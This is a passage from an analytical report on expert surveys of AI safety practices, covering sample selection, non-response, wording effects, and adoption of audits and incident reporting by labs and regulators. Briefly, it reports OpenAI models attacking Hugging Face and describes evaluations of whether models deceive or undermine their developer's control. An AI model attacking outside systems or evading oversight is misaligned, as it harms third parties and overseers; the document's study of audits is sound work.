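| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but both safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep the weights of their most capable models private and make it harder for users to bypass the models' restrictions. The other was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk. By the same cost rule, an expert with those median estimates should support the safeguards at any yearly cost up to 0.85% of the damage such an epidemic would do.

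That could justify quite expensive safeguards. One of these, keeping weights private, would prevent companies from releasing their most capable models openly, and the 2023 survey found less agreement about open-sourcing than about most other practices. The published medians also don't show whether experts with low and high baseline estimates expected the safeguards to remove the same share of the risk. If both groups did, they would disagree about the value of the safeguards as much as about the risk, and both would support the safeguards only if the cost were low enough for the less worried experts.

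Most participants expected the first hypothetical situation, in which AI matches the virologists, to occur only after 2030, but the researchers ran the test with the security organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Experts may therefore be better at judging what would follow from a capability than at predicting when it will arrive, although there is no comparable check on their estimates of epidemics.

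The MIT Delphi also included estimates with and without mitigations, but Saeri and colleagues did not define the mitigations, so the figures can't show whether the experts considered any particular practice worthwhile.

Estimates without stated conditions can also depend on what people expect companies and governments to do. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4's release. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone may therefore give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect safeguards to be adopted, and would have good reason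 to raise it if companies abandoned those safeguards.

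## Who was asked and who answered

Experts may agree on safety practices because most of the practices are cheap, but also because researchers mostly asked people who already cared about AI safety. None of the main surveys sampled people at random, and where the response rate is known, between 45% and 80% of those invited did not take part. The most popular practices in 2023 would still have majority support among everyone invited even if all those who didn't respond had disagreed, but no similar calculation is possible for people who were never invited.

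### How each study found its experts

| Study | Who chose the experts | Invited | Answered | Sectors | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Researchers at GovAI | 92 | 51 (55%) | 25 from AI labs, 13 from academia, 13 from civil society | Not asked |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | Researchers, mainly at the Future of Life Institute | 303 | 76 (25%) | 41% academia, 39% nonprofits, 8% industry | 41% US, 25% EU, 22% UK |
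| *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*, 2024 | The OECD, from its own network, plus outside AI researchers | 379 | 166 (44%) | 26% academia, 24% public sector, 22% private sector, 21% civil society | 31% US, 16% UK, 14% France |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | The researchers, their contacts, and experts who put themselves forward | 826 tracked, others unknown | 272 (20% of those tracked) | 45% universities, 24% other research organisations, 4% frontier AI companies | 43% North America, 36% Europe, 8% Asia |

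The GovAI team admitted that its list probably leaned towards experts it knew. Thirty-three respondents let the team publish their names. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI as an affiliation. At least 11 of the 25 lab respondents therefore probably worked at Google DeepMind. Another respondent, Robert Trager, worked at GovAI and later co-wrote the OECD thresholds survey.

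The OECD's network is an informal group of people from government, business, academia and civil society who already advise the organisation on AI policy. Its members may be more comfortable with rules than the average engineer. The 111 people from outside the network came from institutions such as MIT, OpenAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the median invitee had 2,250 citations.

Saeri and colleagues recruited the most broadly. They emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people they invited in these two ways, 163 completed the survey. The other 109 or so of the 272 panellists (40%) came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Nobody knows how many others saw those invitations and ignored them. The researchers acknowledged that experts who volunteer for a survey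 on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

### Who counts as an expert

Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a track record in AGI safety and governance. They later suggested that future surveys add safety engineers, people from aviation and nuclear power, scholars who study organisations, and early-career researchers. The absence of these groups matters for a practice like third-party audits. AI companies had barely tried such audits in 2023, and someone who has inspected reactors or airlines may know more about how audits fail than an experienced AI researcher does.

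The MIT Delphi had a looser entry rule. Experts needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance, which they confirmed in screening questions. They rated only the risks they specialise in, and Saeri and colleagues warned that people may be especially worried about those risks.

The choice of experts can change a survey's result. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers and people in industry differed by two points on a 1-to-5 scale over whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. A survey of safety researchers alone would have shown firm disagreement with that claim, and a survey of industry alone would have shown mild agreement. The effect depends on the question. The two groups were much closer on whether advanced AI systems will develop a drive for self-preservation (3.71 for safety researchers and 3.36 for industry).

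### Who declined to answer

People are more likely to answer a survey on a subject they care about. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives an example from an earlier survey, in which Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. Among delegates to a conference on artificial general intelligence, 64% replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited. By these figures, the delegates made up about a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the 170 who answered. They also tended to expect such machines sooner than other respondents.

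For the mitigations survey, Uuk and colleagues published the make-up of both the list and the final sample. Their percentages imply these response rates:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Academia | 114 | 31 | 27% |
| Nonprofits | 103 | 30 | 29% |
| AI safety experts | 108 | 29 | 27% |
| Experts in other fields | 195 | 47 | 24% |
| Living in the US | 164 | 31 | 19% |
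| Living elsewhere | 139 | 45 | 32% |
| Senior | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| Junior | 36 | 14 | 39% |

AI safety experts were barely more likely to reply than experts in other fields, so this sample shows little sign of the enthusiasm that skewed Müller and Bostrom's. Industry was more clearly underrepresented, making up 17.2% of the people invited but only 7.9% of those who answered. Uuk and colleagues thought this might have left out practical views on feasibility and tilted the answers towards caution.

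Industry's reduced share of the sample probably has little effect on the overall percentages. Restoring it to 17.2% would change the percentage who agree by 0.093 times the gap between industry and everyone else. If agreement were 40 points lower in industry than among everyone else, the total would fall by less than four points. The bigger problem is that six people are too few to estimate agreement in industry. The original list also gave companies only about a sixth of the places, although companies would have to carry out the measures.

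### What 50 out of 51 can establish

In the 2023 survey, 50 of 51 respondents agreed with each of the seven most popular practices. Statisticians can calculate an exact 95% interval for such a result. Let p be the share of the whole population that agrees. At the lower end of the interval, a random sample of 51 would contain 50 or more people who agree only 2.5% of the time:

p^51 + 51 × p^50 × (1 − p) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 89.6%.

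At the upper end, a sample would contain 50 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p^51 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 99.95%.

The interval runs from about 90% to nearly 100%. It is "exact" only in its arithmetic, which assumes that the 51 people are a random sample from a much larger population. If they were a random sample of the 92 people invited, the interval would be narrower, at about 92% to 99%.

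But the 51 chose themselves by answering. Agreement among all 92 depends on what the other 41 people thought:

| Non-respondents who agree | Agreement among all 92 |
|---|---|
| All 41 | 99% |
| 33 | 90% |
| 20 | 76% |
| None | 54% |

The last row is very unlikely. The GovAI team chose all 92 people by the same criteria, and people miss or ignore emails for many reasons unrelated to their opinions. Anyone who objected to outside audits or risk assessments also had a reason to reply, since the survey was anonymous and was meant to influence best practices. The true figure could be 54% only if almost every supporter replied and almost every opponent didn't. It is more plausible that sceptics were somewhat less likely to spend time on a survey about AGI.

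The 54% figure is still useful because it requires no assumption about why some people didn't respond. Most of the 92 experts invited must have supported each of the seven practices. Most must also have supported pausing development when sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear, since the 47 respondents who agreed are 51% of the 92. But only 37 agreed with notifying a government before deployment, so support among all those invited could have been as low as 40%.

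A lower response rate makes such limits much wider. In the mitigations survey, 66 of the 76 respondents (87%) agreed that third-party audits would reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The other 227 people invited did not respond, so agreement among all 303 could have been anywhere from 22% to 97%. Nobody can calculate the limits for the MIT Delphi because the number of people who saw its open invitations is unknown.

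Small samples make results near 50% the hardest to interpret. In 2023, 16 of 38 respondents (42%) agreed that labs should notify one another before deployment, which was the only practice without majority support. Even if the sample had been random, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 59%, so a majority of the wider field might have supported the practice.

The field is also small, so some people appear in several studies. Jessica Newman and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are named as respondents to the 2023 survey and are also among the MIT Delphi's 188 authors, many of whom sat on its panel. Similar results from two surveys are therefore weaker confirmation than they would be if the two groups were unrelated.

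### Whether safety specialists simply favour safety

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, so a survey of that field will probably find more support for precautions than a survey of computer scientists in general. Self-interest may add to that support, since third-party audits create work for people who know how to test models. Nearly all the 2023 respondents also wanted a significant fraction of lab employees to work on safety, which would mean more jobs for people with their skills.

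One reply is that these are the people who know the practices. A researcher who designs faster training algorithms may never have seen a dangerous capability evaluation and has little reason to know whether one would work. The mitigations survey gives this reply some support, since its AI safety experts did not favour every precaution and mostly did not choose risk assessments done before training.

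More than half of the surveyed experts from other fields also chose third-party audits, though the share was higher among the specialists. A sample full of specialists would therefore exaggerate support for audits.

A weaker defense of the 2023 survey is that lab staff, whose employers would bear the costs, reported the highest average agreement. The published averages conflict with one another, and the GovAI team chose its lab respondents largely for their work on safety and governance. The team was not looking for product managers, sales staff or investors, who would lose more than a safety researcher if a launch were delayed six months for testing. In the OECD thresholds survey, private-sector respondents were less keen than others on several obligations.

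### AI researchers outside the safety field

One way to test for selection is to survey people who were not chosen for their interest in safety. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had recently posted papers on AI to a large online repository. They emailed 99,516 authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries.

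Some 87% of these researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

O'Donovan and colleagues criticised earlier expert surveys, especially the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors. They objected that it treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and that asking for the probability of extinction left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also noted that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. A similar objection applies to the mitigations survey, which came mainly from the Future of Life Institute.

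The 3% is easy to overinterpret, although an open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening. That would be consistent with the 2023 survey, in which nearly half gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Another 4% of the London sample named alignment and control problems, which the team counted separately. Some of the malicious uses people feared could also be catastrophic.

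The London survey also has a serious non-response problem. Its published response rate of 7.6% matches the share of invited people who started the questionnaire, but the team analysed responses from only 4.3% of those invited. With a sample of 4,260, random error is very small, but we can't tell from the sample whether the other 95,000 people would have answered differently.

The results suggest that AI safety specialists have different priorities from most AI researchers. But the published results include no ratings of audits, capability evaluations or incident reporting, so they don't show that most AI researchers would reject the specialists' practices. Someone who worries mainly about malicious use, for example, has good reason to want models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. Other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues cite provide more direct evidence. In a Pew Research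 Center survey, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but shared its desire for more regulation. In a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

### Foreign policy experts

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what AI and its governance would look like in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. Three-quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and one of the experts' main fears was that AI labs would gain power over the governments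 meant to oversee them.

Most respondents to the European policy Delphi worried about weak oversight, so the concern is not confined to people who work on AI safety. But these answers are forecasts, and an expert can predict that regulators will fall behind without wanting labs to commission audits. The expert may even think that this lag is a reason not to write detailed rules. Similarly, more than 70% of the CFR's experts said that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, which is a judgement about politics, not about what companies should do.

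The foreign policy experts also disagreed about how widely the ability to build frontier AI will spread. About 46% expected it to remain with a few actors, while 54% expected dozens to have it. This matters because most of the practices in the other surveys are easier to enforce on a handful of companies. Brandt and Segal do not say how the CFR chose its respondents or how many people declined, so this survey could have selection problems too.

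### The people missing from the samples

Chinese experts are scarce in all the surveys of practices, although China is the closest competitor to the United States in AI. None of the named respondents in 2023 gave a Chinese affiliation. Only nine people in the mitigations survey lived outside the US, the UK and the EU. The MIT Delphi panel had 17 people from all of Asia, compared with 15 from Oceania, where one of the two universities behind the study is based. By contrast, about 300 respondents to the London survey worked in China. However, they had all published in English, and the questionnaire was only in English.

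People from Africa and Latin America are even rarer, with five in total on the MIT panel. Only nine panelists worked at frontier AI companies, so the panel's view that developers bear the most responsibility for AI risks comes almost entirely from people who work elsewhere.

These gaps matter more if governments want to base decisions on expert agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty under which countries would relax limits on AI development once a council of experts agreed that the risk had fallen far enough. Governments that disagreed with the council's view of the risks could reject its judgement, so its membership would matter as much as its method.

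Finke proposes, as a modest start, surveying American and Chinese AI experts on what the risks are and which methods are most promising for addressing each. He expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey could still reveal unexpected common ground. To be comparable with earlier work, it would need to include some of the same practices, offer the questions in Chinese as well as English, and report who declined to answer in each country.

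## How the wording of the statements affects agreement

Even a representative panel would answer differently if researchers reworded the statements. In most of the surveys, experts read a statement in favour of some precaution and rated how far they agreed, usually without seeing an alternative or any drawbacks. Some of the agreement may have come from acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, but vague wording and the omission of drawbacks may also have contributed. These effects need to be considered separately, because a respondent without that habit can still agree with a vague statement.

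### Why people agree with statements

More than a hundred studies have found that some people tend to agree with almost any assertion, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. They describe three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people are polite by temperament and want to avoid friction. Others assume that the researchers believe the statements, and defer to them if they feel lower in social status. Still others stop thinking early, and are likely to agree because people tend to look for reasons why a claim is true before reasons why it is false.

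Survey researchers call such shortcuts satisficing. Krosnick and Presser (2009) explain in *Question and Questionnaire Design* that a careful respondent interprets the question, searches their memory, forms a judgement and then picks the answer that fits it. A respondent in a hurry may skip the search and the judgement and take a cue from the wording. This is more likely if the question is hard, if the respondent isn't used to thinking about the subject, or if they have little motivation to answer well.

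Experts should therefore acquiesce less than the general public. They have thought about the subject, many already have opinions, and they have little reason to feel inferior to the researchers, who are often their colleagues. Education should also reduce acquiescence, since it gives people practice at complex reasoning. But none of the main expert surveys measured acquiescence, and the questionnaires had features that encourage shortcuts. Respondents to the 2023 GovAI survey rated up to 50 statements on one scale, most of them beginning "AGI labs should", and spent about 13 to 15 seconds on each. The size of the effect also depends on the questions and the people, so researchers can't correct the experts' percentages by subtracting a figure from a public poll.

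### Measuring acquiescence with opposite statements

Saris and colleagues describe a test for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group rates the statement that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, and the other rates the statement that they rarely do. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with the first statement should equal the share who disagree with the second.

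A simple model turns this test into an estimate. Let a be the share of people who agree with anything, and s the share of everyone else who support the statement. Then:

agreement with the statement = a + (1 − a)s

agreement with its opposite = a + (1 − a)(1 − s)

Some respondents may agree with a statement whichever way it is worded. If their share is a, and everyone else agrees with exactly one of two opposite statements, the shares agreeing with each statement add up to 1 + a. For example, if 85% of one group agree that labs should commission an outside audit before release, and 30% of a comparable group agree that labs should be free to release without one, the total is 115%, so a is 15%. Support for the audit among everyone else is then (85 − 15) / (100 − 15), or about 82%.

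The correction is only three points, although 15% of the respondents would have agreed with any statement, because the model assumes that their real opinions are divided in the same way as everyone else's. True support would be 70% if none of them really wanted audits and 85% if all of them did.

The model also makes these assumptions:

- The statements are exact opposites. "Usually" and "rarely" are not, since someone who thinks doctors discuss treatments about half the time can disagree with both.
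- Everyone except the yes-sayers takes a side. If 10% of the others chose the midpoint both times, the total would be 2 × 15% + 0.9 × 85% = 106.5%, and the model would put a at 6.5% instead of 15%.
- Nobody disagrees with everything. If a share d of people do, the total is 1 + a − d, and the two habits partly cancel out.
- The same people say yes to both statements, which may fail if one of them sounds absurd.

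### How much acquiescence the expert surveys could contain

Agreeing with any of the 50 statements on the GovAI list means favoring more caution, even for the two that are prohibitions, on unsafe open-sourcing and on large jumps in capability. Nobody can therefore estimate from the published results what share of respondents agree with statements regardless of their content, but the results do give a loose upper limit. Such people would have agreed that labs should notify one another before deployment, so they can make up at most the 42% who agreed, among those who rated that statement.

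Acquiescence of this kind can't explain why some practices were more popular than others. If a fixed share *a* of respondents agree with every statement, the gap between any two practices shrinks to (1 − *a*) times the gap among the other respondents. Agreement with third-party audits was 56 points higher than agreement with notifying other labs. If 15% of respondents agreed with everything, the gap among the rest would be about 66 points. The ranking of practices is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

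A milder form of acquiescence is harder to rule out. Respondents might choose "somewhat agree" to be helpful when they have no real opinion, but still reject ideas they dislike. This could have raised agreement with assessing models before internal use, since half of those who rated that practice chose "somewhat agree". It is a less plausible explanation for the agreement with pre-deployment risk assessment, because 47 of 51 people strongly agreed with that practice.

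The OECD thresholds survey provides better evidence because it included rival statements, and the experts rejected several of them. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had a mean score of −1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents who agree with statements regardless of their content would have scored it at least 1, and everyone else at least −2. If a is the share of such respondents, then a + (1 − a)(−2) can't be greater than −1.43, so a is at most 19%. The true share was probably much smaller, because a could only reach 19% if every other respondent strongly disagreed.

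Pure yes-saying therefore can't account for much of the agreement in that survey. But the idea that companies should set their own limits unsupervised is easy to reject. Saris and colleagues suggest yes-saying may occur mainly among people who lack an opinion on the issue. An expert with firm views on who should set thresholds might still agree by default with a technical statement about how to justify those thresholds.

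### Words that let each reader supply the content

Almost everyone agrees that labs should put "appropriate" restrictions on powerful models, because the word already means the restrictions are the right ones. "Appropriate" appears in four of the GovAI statements and "sufficiently" in three, and 15 statements concern "powerful" models. Standard advice on questionnaires, summarised by Krosnick and Presser, is to choose specific, concrete wording that all respondents will interpret the same way.

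Reversing a vague statement doesn't show whether respondents interpret it the same way. Hardly anyone would agree that labs should not establish appropriate restrictions. If 98% agreed with the original and 2% with the reverse, the total would be 100%, which under the model would mean no acquiescence. Yet half of the respondents might have had in mind a ban on a few dangerous uses, and the other half a rule limiting access to vetted customers.

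If no sensible person would defend the opposite of a statement, experts were almost certain to agree with it, so we learn little from their agreement. Plenty of informed people would dispute the statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, because they think labs should be free to do so after careful testing. Only 57% agreed with that statement, but that result is more informative about what experts believe than the 98% agreement with "appropriate" restrictions.

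Schuett and colleagues called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because practices with broad support could then be made concrete and developed. This is a reasonable defence of using abstract statements as a first step, since a detailed statement can lose supporters over one detail. The two GovAI statements that named particular standards also received unusually many "I don't know" answers.

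Agreement with a broadly worded statement is a poor basis for claiming that experts support a particular rule. Schuett and colleagues wrote that the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice were still up for debate, and these questions are most of what a legislator has to decide. For example, a law on audits must specify who may carry them out, what access auditors get and what happens if a model fails.

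### Costs that the statements leave out

The GovAI statement on audits doesn't mention fees or delays. The list mentions drawbacks for companies mainly to justify exceptions. For example, two statements excuse labs from publishing results if this would "unduly" reveal proprietary information. The percentages don't show whether experts who agreed with audits had considered the drawbacks.

A precisely worded statement can still leave out the drawbacks of a practice. For example, "An accredited auditor should have full access to the model for three months before release" doesn't mention what the company loses if a rival releases first. A statement can also mention a drawback but describe the practice vaguely, such as "Labs should take appropriate precautions even if this delays a release by three months". Researchers would have to vary the precision of the wording and the mention of drawbacks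 separately to learn how much each affects agreement.

### The Unjournal's evaluations of the GovAI paper

The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, published two evaluations of the GovAI paper in May 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the paper highly and considered it valuable for policy and for discussions of AI safety. The second evaluation came through a stream for applied and policy work and involved a minor conflict of interest.

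The Unjournal's evaluators rated the GovAI paper highly, but they tend to give high scores. They score papers from 0 to 100, overall and on criteria such as methods and the strength of the evidence. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 evaluated papers, whose overall scores averaged 74.2. The GovAI paper ranked 31st by its evaluators' mean overall score, though this rank is approximate because two people evaluating the same paper sometimes differed by 30 to 40 points.

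*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (The Unjournal, 2025) gives two main limitations of the survey. The sample may over-represent safety-minded people, and it is hard to infer from abstract agreement what labs would actually do. In the longer quotations in Pacchiardi and Reinstein's forum post, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the first evaluator noted that over 40% of the respondents were affiliated with AGI labs, and thought this made the risk of a sympathetic sample particularly important. A stronger reason for that concern is that GovAI chose many of its lab respondents for their work on safety and governance.

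The first evaluator also thought the statements captured "agreement in principle" without making respondents consider trade-offs, and asked whether they would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed product releases. This is the most useful criticism of the survey because the next one could include that question.

The second evaluator, who worried that lab staff were endorsing their own employers' practices, suggested setting an explicit rule for which practices to include. Such a rule would also help if researchers prefer practices that people in the field already recommend. In that case, unpopular ideas rarely reach the questionnaire, and the average agreement across 50 statements partly reflects how the researchers chose them. Adding 20 proposals that most experts dislike would lower the average even if the experts' opinions stayed the same.

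Schuett and colleagues concluded that labs need to improve their risk management, especially their risk governance. One evaluator found this plausible but could not see how it followed from the results. The objection is fair for the ratings alone, because respondents said what labs should do, not what they were doing. But the researchers had combined the ratings with their own search of public information, in which they found no sign that labs had, for example, a chief risk officer. That makes the conclusion reasonable, though it depends partly on evidence from outside the survey. The second evaluator wanted more caveats in the stated results, since agreement "could indicate a host of different things".

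The Unjournal's list of publications, as updated in July 2026, includes no response from Schuett and colleagues. This is not unusual, as only 16 of the 57 papers that Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked received a formal written response from their authors. The GovAI paper had already acknowledged several of the problems, but it gives no rule for choosing statements. In August 2025, Reinstein called for a follow-up survey that would take sample selection and question design "more seriously".

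### Voters agree about as often as experts

High agreement with safety statements doesn't require any expertise. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters questioned 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Three of the items asked whether people agreed with a requirement for controlling advanced AI:

| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% |
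| Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI | 84% |
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled | 82% |

On average, 85.2% of respondents to the GovAI survey agreed with each practice. Voters agreed at a similar rate but with different statements, so the similarity doesn't show that voters and experts hold the same views, or that the experts answered carelessly. People may be right to want an off switch without knowing how to build one, so agreement of around 85% isn't by itself a sign of specialist knowledge. Expert surveys are most useful where the answers depend on such knowledge.

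In the same poll, 57% chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. An agree/disagree statement names no alternative, so each respondent has to imagine one. An expert who compares outside audits with no testing at all will probably agree that labs should commission them. The same expert might prefer that a government laboratory do the testing, but can't express that preference by agreeing or disagreeing.

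Voters also had to choose between broad policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Asking voters whether they agreed with three separate statements could not have established this order of preference.

Forced-choice questions can also be loaded. The option for standards included an explicit promise to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while under the option for no regulation, users would bear all responsibility. The majority might have been smaller if the question had described the drawbacks of standards and the benefits of faster progress.

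### Better questions

Researchers could change the question about audits in several ways:

| Change | Example | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the statement | Labs should be free to release powerful models without an outside audit | Acquiescence | What kind of audit people imagine, and at what cost |
| Force a choice | Should an outside company or a government body test the model? | Acquiescence, and the missing alternative | Options that the researchers left out |
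| Ask directly | How much would an outside audit reduce the risk of a serious accident: not at all, a little, a lot? | Acquiescence | Whether the respondent knows the answer |
| State a cost | Should labs commission an audit if it delays release by three months? | Missing costs | What the auditor does in those months |
| Describe a design | Should an accredited auditor be able to fine-tune the model and block its release? | Vagueness | Whether people reject the idea or only one detail |

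Some evidence favors direct questions over agree/disagree statements. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, a large survey that uses random samples. They calculated the quality of each question, the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in opinion. For two questions about doctors, average quality across 14 countries was about 0.75 in the direct format, but between 0.18 and 0.40 with agree/disagree statements. On a third question, whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, the direct format scored only 0.21, which the researchers thought was because respondents didn't know. Experts could have the same difficulty when asked about the effect of audits that nobody has tried on a large scale.

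The value of direct questions is also in dispute. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) reports little evidence that rewriting the answer options in this way improves the data, although the American National Election Study had recently made this change. Keeping some of the old statements would also make it easier to compare new results with those of 2023.

Reversed statements are difficult to use in small expert surveys. If everyone rates both versions, respondents may notice the reversal and make their answers consistent. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least 20 minutes should separate related questions, but the median respondent finished the whole GovAI survey in 11 minutes. Giving each version to a random half of the sample avoids this problem but makes the estimate very imprecise. With 51 people and the percentages in the earlier example, the estimate of *a* would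 be 15%, plus or minus about 23 points. Reducing the margin to five points would require more than 1,000 experts, probably more than the field could supply.

A mixed list would work better, with each expert rating statements in favour of some precautions and against others, but never both for the same precaution. A person who favours precautions would then agree with about half the list, so someone who agrees with everything would stand out. The statements against precautions would have to be ones an informed sceptic might defend, such as "Labs should be free to decide for themselves when a model is ready".

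To measure how much of a burden experts would tolerate from a safety practice, researchers could ask for a number, such as the longest delay they would accept for an outside audit. Krosnick and Presser recommend open questions for quantities, because a list of ranges hints at what the researchers consider normal. If 50 of 51 experts would accept a week, 36 a month and 14 six months, the answers would show near-unanimous support for the principle and how that support falls as the delay grows. Because the labs would bear the cost of the delay, it would be worth comparing the answers of lab staff with everyone else's.

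## Whether companies and laws have adopted the practices experts endorsed

By late 2026, companies and legislators had adopted some version of all five practices compared below, including two that respondents to the 2023 GovAI survey rated near the bottom. Most of these versions require less than the statements the experts rated, or leave the hard decisions to the company. There is no evidence that the surveys led companies or legislators to adopt the practices.

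The two sets of rules that matter most are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to give companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which describes how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

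| Practice (2023 mean) | Companies in late 2026 | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits (1.80) | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI on negotiated terms | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Companies disclose what role third parties played |
| Incident reporting (1.72) | OpenAI has made some incidents public | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
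| Pausing when dangerous capabilities appear (1.61) | OpenAI paused twice in 2026, by its own decision | Companies proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable | Companies follow their own frameworks |
| Risk assessment before internal use (0.97) | OpenAI requires a review | Assessment during development of models bound for the market | Frameworks cover internal use, and the state gets regular summaries |
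| Notifying a state actor before release (0.90) | OpenAI works with US and UK government testers | A report to the AI Office by release | A public report by release, but no advance notice |

Schuett and colleagues explained where their statements came from, giving audits as an example of a practice labs were planning in 2023 and incident reporting as an example of a proposal from the literature. They did not mention the other three practices in that explanation.

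### Who controls an audit

The 2023 statement was that labs should "commission" audits, which already let them choose the auditor. Outside testing had begun by then. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past assessments going back to those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies have given it model access and free usage.

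Until recently, the company also controlled what the auditor could publish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so assessors needed OpenAI's written permission to publish anything alarming they found in those outputs. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, regardless of their findings.

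The terms of evaluators' access changed in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

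A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of them published their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour, and says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

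| | OpenAI's usual terms, 2025 | Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Access | Mostly models meant for release, with more if a test needs it | A few models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests and records | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Similar to an employee's |
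| Control over the report | OpenAI approves it | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing on internal-only models may appear | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |

Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These conditions may discourage employees from raising doubts about a safety test. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

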